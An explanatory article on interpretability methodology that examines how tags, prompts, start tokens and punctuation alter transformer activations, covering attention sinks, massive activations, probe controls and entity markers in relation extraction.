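# How Markers, Delimiters and Elicitation Prompts Change the Activations They Help to Measure

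## How an added token changes a model's activations

A language model turns text into *activations*, vectors of numbers that it updates at every stage of processing. Interpretability researchers measure activations to find out what information a model carries about its input, such as whether a statement is true or which person a sentence describes. Their results help people build lie detectors and steer what a model writes.

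Plain text often has no obvious place to measure a model's activations, so researchers wrap a name in tags, append "Yes" or "No" to a statement, or put a question before it. A *marker* is any token that a researcher adds in order to find or read a span, a position or a concept. An *elicitation prompt* is a question or instruction meant to make the model represent or express the property under study, and a *template* is the fixed wording that surrounds every test item. Because a model computes its activations from everything in the input, an added tag or question can change the quantity that the researcher wanted to measure.

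### Tokens, layers and attention

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running sum. Each token position has a *residual stream*, which is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each new layer computes something from that sum and adds the result to it. Unless noted otherwise, "activation" here means the residual stream at one token position after one layer. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The *read position* is the token at which a researcher takes the activation.

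Each layer has an MLP, which works on each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions through units called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. The match between one position's query and another position's key gives a score. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Its output at the querying position is the weighted sum of the values. Saying that one token "attends to" another means only that this weight is substantial.

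### Probes, directions and two scores

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a separate standard logistic probe for each layer to convert the result into a probability that the model's answer is "True".

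A researcher computes a *mean-difference direction* without any fitting, by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses this method to separate texts that look like a test from texts that look like real use. Either method yields a *direction*, a vector along which the property supposedly varies.

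This literature often uses *cosine similarity* and *AUROC*. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If a template adds the same vector to every activation, all of a fixed linear probe's scores shift by the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, so AUROC does not change, but accuracy at a fixed threshold may fall sharply.

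### Which activations an addition can reach

In most current language models, a *causal mask* sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero. In the first layer, a token's activation therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. Each later layer applies the same mask to activations that already obey this limit, so the limit holds at every layer. A prefix can therefore change the activations of all the text after it, but a suffix cannot change the activations of the text before it. If a word sits between two tags, only the opening tag can change its activation.

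BERT has no causal mask, so each token attends in both directions, and either a prefix or a suffix can change the activations at the content tokens. A finding about suffixes in BERT therefore does not carry over to a left-to-right model unless researchers read the activations at the suffix or later.

A suffix can still affect measurements of the content's activations in two ways. Its first characters can merge with the last characters of the content into a different token, which changes the content itself. And some studies average activations over the whole input, so the average includes the suffix's positions even though the suffix doesn't change the activations before it.

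A suffix does provide new positions to read from. An early token's activations cannot carry information about later tokens, so *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) fed the model the same text twice and read from the second copy, where every token has the full first copy before it. This improved scores on a standard text-embedding benchmark by over 9% without any fine-tuning. The first copy's activations were unchanged, so the gain came from reading at the second copy's positions.

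The input format of chat models places fixed tokens after the user's instruction, and researchers can read activations at these positions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses one probe for each combination of layer and suffix position to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will succeed at a task. The bare text does not contain these tokens, so removing them also removes the positions where activations are read, and no exactly equivalent reading is available without them.

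In a left-to-right model, a prefix has the same activations whatever text follows it, but a suffix's activations depend on the content before it once they have passed through the first attention layer. For example, the token "Yes" has different activations after different statements.

### One attention head by hand

An added token that can affect the content's activations does so in two ways. Later tokens take in its value when they attend to it, and they have less attention weight left for other tokens. A head with two content tokens can illustrate both effects. Suppose that, before the token is added, the content tokens have scores of 1 and 0 at the read position. The exponentials are 2.718 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the content tokens' values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head's output is (0.73, 0.27).

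Adding a marker with score 2 raises the total by its exponential, 7.389, to 11.107. The weights become 0.245 and 0.090 for the content and 0.665 for the marker. The output depends on the marker's value.

| Marker | Weights: content, content, marker | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.731, 0.269, none | (0.73, 0.27) |
| score 2, value (0, 0) | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | (0.24, 0.09) |
| score 2, value (0, 2) | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | (0.24, 1.42) |
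| score 0, value (0, 2) | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | (0.58, 0.64) |

If the marker's value is (0, 0), the head's output shrinks to about a third of its former length but keeps its direction. This can still change the direction of the residual stream, because the head's output is added to other vectors there. If the marker's value is (0, 2), the head's output turns by 60 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the old output).

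In the last row, the same marker has a score of 0. This can easily happen with another text, because the score depends on the query at the read position, which depends on the text. The marker now shifts the output by (−0.15, +0.37) relative to the marker-free output, less than a third of the earlier shift of (−0.49, +1.15).

There is a general formula behind the table. Write λ for the share of the weight that goes to the marker. Then

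new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × marker's value

and the shift is λ × (marker's value − old output). He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this form for prefixes of any length, with an average of the prefix's values in place of the single value. Content enters the shift twice, through λ and through the old output. Even a marker whose key and value never vary will move two different texts by different amounts, and usually in different directions.

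The ratio of the two content weights is 2.718 in every row of the example. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that, within a single attention layer, any prefix scales down the weights on the content without changing their proportions. They confirmed this in the first layer of LLaMA, an open language model from Meta.

The rule holds only in the first layer. After that layer, each content position holds a mixture of its old vector and the marker's value. The next layer's attention scores come from multiplying pairs of these mixtures, and Petrov and colleagues expanded the product into four terms. One is constant, one varies with the querying token, one varies with the token it might attend to, and the last is the old score scaled down. Because of the third term, from the second layer on a marker can change which content token gets the most weight.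 Their derivation leaves out MLPs and the residual stream's direct path, which give the marker further ways to affect activations. Consistent with the derivation, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports measurements in which learned prefixes substantially alter attention patterns, and longer prefixes alter them more.

### Shifted positions

An added token also shifts the position of every token after it. If five tokens are added before a sentence, its first word starts at position six instead of position one. How much this matters depends on the model. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations at each position over thousands of texts to isolate the part that depends on position alone. On ordinary web text, the size of that part relative to the full activations, averaged over layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.78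 in BERT and only 0.14 in Llama 2.

The likely reason is how the models encode order. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each absolute position, while Llama 2 encodes the distance between tokens inside the attention computation. In Llama 2, a prefix therefore leaves the encoded distances between content tokens unchanged, while a token inserted in the middle increases the distances between the tokens on either side of it. Song and Zhong also found that the positional part changes smoothly from one position to the next, so a shift of a few tokens should usually have little effect. The first position is an exception because many attention heads put a large share of their weight on it, a pattern called an *attention sink*.

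### Average, content, marker and interaction

These effects fit into one equation. Take many texts, put each of them into several templates, and record the activation every time. Then

activation = average + content effect + marker effect + interaction

The average is over all texts and templates. The content effect of a text is its mean over the templates, minus the average. The marker effect of a template is its mean over the texts, minus the average. The *interaction* is the remainder, which is the part of the marker's effect that depends on the content it is attached to.

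A common correction is to compute a template's mean activation over all texts and subtract it from each text's activation. *Empty-template subtraction*, which instead subtracts the activation from running the template without any content, has a similar aim. Subtracting the mean removes the average and the marker effect but leaves the interaction, which researchers can't distinguish from the content effect if they use only one template.

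In the worked example, suppose text A gives the marker a score of 2, text B gives it a score of 0, and the marker's value is (0, 2). Without the marker, the two texts have identical outputs, (0.73, 0.27), so no probe on this head could separate them. With the marker, A's output is (0.24, 1.42) and B's is (0.58, 0.64). Subtracting their mean, (0.41, 1.03), leaves (−0.17, 0.39) for A and (0.17, −0.39) for B. A probe would now separate A from B perfectly, using a difference that did not exist at this read position before the marker was added. The difference may still reflect something real about the texts, since their queries differed, but it is a difference in how each text combines with the marker.

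Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) isolated the marker effect in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* They ran a template and each online comment from a toxicity dataset through the model separately, then averaged the two resulting vectors. On BERT's last layer, linear probes for toxicity scored between 60.47 and 60.49 with every template, against 60.47 with none. Averaging in the same template vector shifts every comment's vector uniformly, which doesn't affect a probe trained on the shifted data. Probe scores did change when the same templates and comments went through the model together, so the change must come from something other than a uniform shift.

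The closest measurement of interactions in language models concerns grammar instead of markers. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied the same four-part equation to words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. Across six models, the interaction between word and class was close to zero in the starting vectors and grew with depth. By the last layer, it made up between 5% and 24% of the structure that word and class together account for. For nouns against verbs, the interaction was larger than the effect of class itself. After the researchers removed the word's own effect and the direction shared by all nouns and verbs, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the best case, where chance is 50%.

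The interaction could be smaller for an inserted tag, which is not a part of speech, but there is reason to expect one by default. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages that had no interaction in them. Networks with a nonlinear step still developed a small but detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false positives alone, while purely linear networks cannot develop one.

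In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 queries through 17 models, with and without each of 20 short preambles, and compared the activations layer by layer. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same internal arrangement, and counted a layer as altered when the score fell below 0.95. Preambles that assign a persona altered 50% of layers on average, while safety instructions altered 7%. Yet a linear probe could identify the type of preamble at every layer. Centered kernel alignment subtracts the mean over tokens before comparing activations, so it does not detect a vector added equally to all tokens. If safety instructions mostly add such a vector, that would explain why they altered few layers but could still be identified, though the study does not test this explanation directly.

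### Three controls

The simplest check is a *marker-free control*, which repeats the measurement on the same content without the marker or prompt. If the property is still readable, the marker did not create it. If the reading changes, the marker matters, but the comparison doesn't show whether its meaning, its length or its presence alone caused the change. The control is also imperfect when the original measurement reads activations at a marker token, because removing the marker removes that position. A researcher can read at the last content token instead, but this changes both the position and the input.

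A *template-swapped control* keeps the content and changes the wording, which can rule out that a result depends on one particular phrasing. The strength of the test depends heavily on how different the new wording is. Swapping a question for a close paraphrase doesn't rule out that any question would have had the same effect. Among the personas that Usama and Chang tried, "Shakespearean actor" altered 61% of layers and "kindergarten teacher" 36%, although both are instructions of the same kind.

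To rule out added length as the cause of a result, researchers need a *matched-filler control*, which replaces the template with one that has the same number of tokens but whose words are unrelated to the property being measured. The filler shifts positions by the same amount and gives the model equally many extra tokens to attend to. It is not neutral, however, because a string of unrelated words is odd text, and its tokens may draw more or less attention weight than the words they replace.

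The choice of control can change the conclusion. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested prompts such as "Is this a toxic comment?" and lists of random words, which they did not match in length one by one. On the toxicity and sentiment datasets, BERT's probes generally improved with any template, including random words, so a comparison with plain text alone would make the whole gain look like an effect of relevant wording. Relevant wording still helped significantly more than random words in BERT, but not in RoBERTa or GPT-2, and GPT-2's probes did worse with every kind of template than with none.

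All three controls vary the marker and leave the rest of the test items as the researcher wrote them. Wilam (2026) argues in *Calibrated concept profiles* that this is too narrow, because a handwritten template also fixes many undeclared features, such as length and neighbouring words. For Python code, he instead samples the surroundings of a construct at the rates found in real programs. He then subtracts readings of the same token in another role, such as "for" inside a comment instead of at the head of a loop. He also repeats the analysis with the labels of the two sets shuffled, and discounts any reading that is no stronger than the shuffled result.

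## Start tokens and punctuation

Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a special *beginning-of-sequence* token (BOS) in front of every input. BOS has no meaning of its own, but in many models BOS and punctuation tokens receive most of the attention, and their activations contain entries thousands of times larger than a typical one. Adding, deleting or moving one of these tokens can therefore change measurements elsewhere in the text, and researchers can easily add or omit BOS without noticing.

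### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks usually form at the first token, but later tokens can also draw much of the attention. To measure a sink, researchers average the weight that each attention head gives to the token and calculate the share of heads where this average exceeds a threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.8 and found that BOS was a sink for 46% of heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) and 78% in the largest (405 billion). Below, *sink rate* means the share of heads where the average exceeds 0.3.

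The tokens that act as sinks often have *massive activations*. A massive activation is a single entry of an activation vector. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the term to entries that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-13B, the two largest entries were 1,264 and 781, against a median of 0.4. They always occurred at the first token, in the same two of the vector's 5,120 dimensions. Llama-2-7B also had massive activations at the first period or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B had them at several punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

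Sun and colleagues then overwrote these entries in Llama-2-7B at the layer where they first appear. They tracked *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. Setting four entries to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while replacing them with their averages over other texts left it at 5.47. The model needs these entries to predict text, but their values barely depend on which text it is processing.

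Some models depend on them much less. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. Zeroing the entries raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 30.42 to 30.57 in GPT-2 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B.

Massive activations can produce sinks through normalization. Before computing attention, each layer of a Llama model divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. When two of the 5,120 entries are 1,264 and 781, the root mean square is about 21, so a typical entry of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02. The massive entries then dominate, and different tokens that carry them become nearly identical. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama-2-7B for the word "Who" and a line break. Such tokens have nearly the same key and value in every text, so they can serve as a fixed place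 for a head's attention.

### Why models form sinks

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it must attend to something, but it can keep its output small by putting most of that weight on a token with a very small value, like the zero-value marker in the worked example above. Barbero and colleagues argue that this helps models because attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' activations too similar to tell apart. They call this problem *over-mixing*.

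They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one input token can alter another token's final activation. Information can travel between the two tokens along many routes through the layers. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, and the limit grows with the sum of these products. Attention on a sink leaves less weight for the other tokens, so the products shrink and the limit falls.

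Several of their experiments fit this account. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in an input to Gemma 7B, the other tokens' activations changed much more if BOS was missing. Small models they trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed many. One head in Gemma 7B attended to BOS by default and switched away when the previous token was an apostrophe. In the example they plotted, BOS had the smallest value vector of any token.

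Later work disputes how sinks arise and how strong they should be. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B the length of the first token's activation vector and the attention the token receives both jump around layer 2, and concludes that the long vector triggers the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations, rather than of the rule that attention weights sum to 1. In its experiments, models got worse when sinks were removed completely but improved when sinks were moderately weakened.

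Two results suggest that attention sinks do not require massive activations. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a different function in place of normalization. Its largest activation was 47, compared with 1,416 in the standard version, yet attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, found that when a BOS token was moved to the middle of a text in Mistral-7B-v0.3, it became a sink before the layer where its massive activations appeared. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks also depend on the design of the attention heads, becoming steadily more common as the size of each head's vectors rose from 8 to 128.

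Researchers also disagree about what a sink does. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two readings, in which a sink is either a null position for heads that have nothing useful to attend to or a staging area where the model stores information for later use. In a left-to-right model, the second reading cannot explain a sink at the first token, because that token's activation cannot contain information about the text after it. It could still explain a sink at a period in the middle of a text.

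Kiya and colleagues asked why the first position becomes a sink. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output contains only its own value. When they imposed the same restriction on the 16th token of texts without BOS, the sink rate there rose from 0.01 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7B and from 0 to 0.51 in Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.04 to 0.15 in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key had little effect. This explains how a sink can form and is compatible with the view that sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing. It also implies that in most of these models, a tag or label that starts an input without BOS will probably become the sink itself.

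### Removing the start token

Owen and colleagues measured perplexity with and without BOS. The figures below are for a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
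| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 |

Without BOS, Gemma-7B can barely predict text. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models in the table had no massive activations without BOS. The Gemma 3 models still had them, but they were much smaller than with BOS.

Differences in training probably explain much of this. Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters, some of them always with BOS at the start of the input. Removing BOS from the input of one of those models cut its sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised its prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed BOS had learned to use whatever token came first as a sink, so its sink rate was 65% with or without BOS, and its loss barely changed.

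Activations can change even when perplexity stays stable. When Sun and colleagues put BOS in front of texts for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the massive activations stayed at the same positions. BOS now occupied the first position, so the word that used to be there should have lost its massive activations. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports this result for a text that began with "Summer". The massive activations moved from "Summer" to BOS, while the first period in Llama-2-7B kept its own. In Mixtral, Sun and colleagues saw some massive activations move to BOS from other tokens.

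A start token can affect activations well into the text. Oh and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B ran without BOS, massive activations appeared at the first period and not at the first word. Adding BOS removed them from the period. A researcher who reads activations at that period would see a huge difference between the two runs, even though the sentence is the same.

### Moving the start token

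These experiments don't show whether BOS becomes a sink because of its identity or its position. To separate the two, Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the 16th token in 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each and recorded the sink rate at both positions.

| Model | 1st position, before swap | 1st position, after swap | 16th position, before swap | 16th position, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
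| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Both first position and the BOS token matter, but their relative importance depends on the model. In the two Llama models, an ordinary word in first position was almost as strong an attention sink as BOS had been. In Mistral, most of the effect moved with BOS, which agrees with the finding that Mistral's first word has no massive activations.

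The Llama-2-7B result conflicts with that of Oh and colleagues, who found no massive activations at BOS when they inserted it in the middle or at the end of a short text. They placed BOS after the first period, which already had massive activations in that model. If the model produces them only at the first separator, BOS may have come too late in the text to have them. Neither paper tests this explanation.

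### Pronoun features that followed the first position

The special status of the first token can make a measurement appear to detect a concept. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* while looking for grammatical categories in Llama-3-8B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction has a *latent*, a number that is zero unless the direction is in use. Researchers often try to interpret a latent by looking at the words on which it is active.

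The autoencoder had 131,072 latents and took its input from layer 30 of the model. Using a large collection of annotated English text, Bondielli and colleagues selected a small group of latents for each part of speech. They then checked these groups on simple sentences they built from templates such as "I see the dog", "I have a dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". Some latents were consistently active on the pronoun "I".

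In these sentences, however, the pronoun is always the first token. Nine of the twelve templates begin with "I", and the other three begin with "There", which the annotation scheme also counts as a pronoun. A latent that detects pronouns and one that detects the first token would produce identical results on all twelve.

To separate the two, the researchers put "1." in front of each sentence, as in "1. I saw the cute cat". The pronoun kept its role but was no longer first. In the example they report, the latents that had been active on "I" were active on "1" instead, and they say the same happened in every other case they tested. Pronoun detectors should have stayed active on "I", so these latents were responding to the first position.

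In the annotated text, where pronouns occur in many positions, a classifier using only the selected latents still identified them with 95% precision and 93% recall, so the result does not mean that the model lacks information about pronouns. The error was in the interpretation of particular latents, and it arose because the templates never varied the pronoun's position. A prefix that changed the position without changing the sentence's meaning exposed the error. Plain text without any marker might not have done so, since many English sentences begin with a pronoun.

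### Deleting punctuation from the input

Punctuation marks within a text can hold information about what came before them. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words such as "the", and worst from nouns.

They also deleted all punctuation from the questions in two benchmarks and measured the accuracy of four models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. On BABILong, which hides relevant facts in about 4,000 tokens of distracting text, it fell from 37.3% to 32.2% in Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 35.9% in Llama-3-8B. Deleting common function words lowered MMLU accuracy more, from 43.0% to 36.5% in Llama-3-8B. When they had GPT-4o remove only the function words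 and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning, accuracy still fell in every model on both benchmarks.

The lower scores are consistent with models using punctuation to store context, but deleting the punctuation also produces unusual text, removes sentence boundaries, shifts the positions of later tokens and can eliminate an attention sink. A control that deletes the same number of other tokens would not separate all of these possible causes.

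### Overwriting the activations at punctuation

Overwriting activations inside the model avoids some of these problems because the input text stays the same. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did this with small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma. They first trained each model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The trained models reached 93% to 96% accuracy.

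In one test, the researchers zeroed the activations at all periods and question marks at a single layer, and called those tokens *necessary* at that layer if accuracy collapsed. In the opposite test, they zeroed the activations at all other tokens and called the periods and question marks *sufficient* if accuracy stayed high. In GPT-2, periods and question marks were both necessary and sufficient at five of twelve layers. In DeepSeek this was true only at the first layer, and in Gemma at none.

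The researchers also replaced the activation at the first period with the one from a different prompt, then asked the model a question about the other prompt's first sentence. If the activation at the period summarizes the sentence before it, the model should answer as though it had read the other sentence. DeepSeek did this in just over 20% of cases at most layers, but in about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2's rate also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma showed almost no effect.

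Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 compresses information into punctuation because it handles only short texts. Differences in training could also contribute, since they retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small number of added weights for DeepSeek and Gemma. The question mark also comes at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, so its importance in GPT-2's last five layers may come mostly from its position.

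Setting activations to zero can be misleading in a model that relies on a sink. The sufficiency test zeroes the activations of every token except periods and question marks, so it also zeroes those of BOS if the input has one. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing only the massive activations raised perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73 in a standard Gemma-2-2B, the model that Chauhan and colleagues adapted. Gemma could fail the test at some layers because it lost its sink, even if the punctuation held the relevant information. Replacing the activations with averages, as Sun and colleagues did, would keep the sink and make the test fairer.

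### Norms, averages and comparisons between runs

Massive activations can dominate any measure that combines tokens. In Llama-2-13B, the two largest entries of the first token's activation are nearly the same in every text, and they alone give it a length, or *norm*, of at least 1,486. In an average over 20 tokens, the first token contributes a vector of length 74. Suppose that the other 19 tokens together contribute a vector of length 20 in each of two texts, and that these two vectors are at right angles to each other and to the first token's. The cosine similarity between the two averages is then 0.93, but it would be 0 without the first token.

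Leaving out the first token does not always remove massive activations from an average. In Llama-2-7B, the first period or line break also has them, so an average over a text with a period can differ sharply from one over a text without. A template that adds the only period to a text would create such a difference. Checking the norm of each token's activation before averaging would reveal these cases. Taking the median across tokens for each entry of the activation vector, or scaling every token's activation to the same norm before averaging, would limit their influence, though each measures something slightly different from a plain average.

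Runs need the same start token to be comparable. If only one run of Gemma-7B has BOS, the comparison is between a working model and a broken one. Even in a model whose perplexity barely changes without BOS, the massive activations may move to different tokens. Without BOS, deleting an opening tag to make a marker-free control causes the same problem. The first word of the content becomes the first token and may become a sink, which would change its activation a great deal for reasons unrelated to the tag's meaning. Starting both runs with BOS largely avoids this, since Oh and colleagues found massive activations at an initial BOS in all the model families they tested.

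## Tags around the entities in a sentence

Relation extraction is the task of naming the relation a text expresses between two entities, such as people, places or companies. "The Olympics will take place in Paris, the capital of France" expresses one relation between Paris and France and another between the Olympics and Paris. A single vector for the whole sentence doesn't indicate which pair the researcher is asking about. In 2019, two groups that adapted BERT to this task solved the problem by putting tags around the two names. Both groups measured how much the tags helped.

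### Three inputs and three read positions

In *Matching the Blanks*, Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues (2019) gave BERT each sentence in one of three forms. The first was the plain sentence. The second added a learned vector to the starting vector of every token in the first name, and a different learned vector to those in the second name. These were new versions of BERT's *segment embeddings*, which normally show which of two sentences a token belongs to. The third inserted four new tokens around the names, as in "[E1] Paris [/E1], the capital of [E2] France [/E2]".

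They also compared three read positions in the last layer. The first was CLS, a special token at the start of every BERT input that is often used as a summary of the sentence. The second was the names. For each name, they took the largest value of each vector entry across its tokens, then joined the two names' vectors end to end. The third was the pair of opening tags, which exists only in the tagged input.

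For each combination they *fine-tuned* BERT, which means they continued training it on labelled examples of the task. The table gives scores on development data. The first three columns show F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. The FewRel column shows accuracy on a matching task, in which the model must find which of five example sentences expresses the same relation as a new one.

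| Input | Read position | SemEval 2010 | KBP37 | TACRED | FewRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | CLS | 71.6 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 85.2 |
| Plain | Names | 78.8 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Added vectors | Names | 79.1 | 32.5 | 63.9 | 87.5 |
| Tags | CLS | 81.2 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Tags | Names | 80.4 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 87.6 |
| Tags | Opening tags | 82.1 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 88.9 |

In the first row, nothing identifies the pair. Reading at the names instead of CLS raises the TACRED score from 23.4 to 66.7 with no change to the input. Inserting tags while still reading at CLS raises it almost as much, to 65.7. So most of the benefit of tags at CLS on TACRED seems to come from identifying the pair, which reading at the names can do equally well. On KBP37, however, tags raise the score from 48.3 to 68.2 even when the classifier reads at the names, and the paper does not explain why. On FewRel, tags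 make almost no difference unless the classifier reads at them.

Wu and He (2019), in *Enriching Pre-trained Language Model with Entity Information for Relation Classification*, used ordinary symbols as tags, as in "The $ kitchen $ is the last renovated part of the # house #." Their system, R-BERT, combined the activation at CLS with the average activation over each entity. They then removed the tags, the entity activations, or both, and measured F1 on the SemEval test set.

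| | CLS only | CLS and names |
|---|---|---|
| Without signs | 81.09 | 87.98 |
| With signs | 87.99 | 89.25 |

Putting tags around the names and having the classifier read at the names each add 6.9 points alone, but only 8.2 together. The two changes must have largely the same effect, since the tags add just 1.3 points once the classifier reads at the names.

That job is easy on SemEval, because each sentence has only two target entities. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Multiple-Relations in One-Pass with Pre-Trained Transformers*, marked entities inside BERT's attention computation without inserting any tokens. On SemEval, this raised F1 only from 88.8 to 89.0 when the classifier already took its input from the positions of the entity names. On ACE 2005, where a passage can contain many pairs, it raised average F1 from 58.9 to 63.1.

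### Shifted indices

Inserting tags changes the positions of the tokens a researcher wants to read. Suppose each word and punctuation mark in the Olympics sentence is one token and CLS is at position 0. "Paris" is then at position 7 and "France" at 12. With tags, "Paris" moves to 8 and "France" to 15, while the opening tags occupy 7 and 14. The first name moves by one place, the words between the names by two, the second name by three and the rest of the sentence by four. A program that still read position 12 for "France" would get "capital" instead.

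Such errors are easy to make. *Matching the Blanks* updates the positions of the names correctly, but its formula for the second opening tag, presumably because of a misprint, gives position 10 in this example, which is the comma. Systems still insert tags in this way, and some now check the result. *U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026* (2026), which extracts relations from Arabic text, inserts tags at exact character positions and checks after tokenization that all the required tags are still there.

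The tags also increase the distance between "Paris" and "France" from five places to seven, though Song and Zhong's results suggest that such small shifts have little effect.

### Marking a span without inserting tokens

Adding a vector to a name's tokens avoids the shift. It also adds no new token that could draw attention away from the content, and no new position to read from. But it is still an intervention, because it changes the name's starting vector and, through attention, the activations of other tokens.

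Results for added vectors are mixed. Baldini Soares and colleagues found that they were no better than plain text on FewRel and much worse on KBP37. Wang and colleagues found that vectors added at the input raised the average on ACE 2005 from 58.9 to 61.4 when the model processed one pair at a time. Their own method, which adds learned vectors to the keys and values inside attention, chosen according to each word's distance from an entity, did better.

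The best method may depend on the dataset. *AutoRC* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) ran an automated search over ways of marking and reading entities. The search selected tags for a set of medical records, but for a dataset of definitions it chose to replace the entities with placeholder tokens. The researchers suggest that placeholders helped with the definitions because the entities were often long. Added vectors are still in use. *Structured Extraction of Process Structure Properties Relationships in Materials Science* (2025) adds one vector for an entity's type and another to mark the entity whose relations the model should find.

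### Finding information or creating it

A higher score with tags could mean that BERT already represents the relation when it processes the plain sentence, and the tags help the classifier find it. It could also mean that the tags cause BERT to form a representation of the pair that it otherwise wouldn't. In the plain sentence, the activation at "Paris" is the same whether the researcher pairs Paris with France or with the Olympics, but it can differ between the two pairs when they are tagged.

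Zhong and Chen (2020), in *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction*, argue that different entity pairs need different representations. In "MORPA is a fully implemented parser for a text-to-speech system", the words "is a" are crucial to the relation between "MORPA" and "parser", but not to the relation between "MORPA" and "text-to-speech".

They also built a faster version of their system that comes close to separating the two explanations. It puts the tags at the end of the input but gives them the same position numbers as the first and last tokens of the names. The tags can attend to the text but not the other way round, so the activations of the words do not depend on the tags, and the system can compute those activations once for many pairs.

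This change lowered F1 by 1.0 to 1.3 points on the ACE05 and SciERC datasets. A classifier using tags that state the entity types beat an untagged one given the same type information by 1.6 points on ACE05 and 4.0 on SciERC. The comparison is rough because these gains were measured on development data and the drops on test data. It suggests that most of the tags' benefit on SciERC did not require changing the words' activations, while on ACE05 changes to the activations may account for more than half of the benefit.

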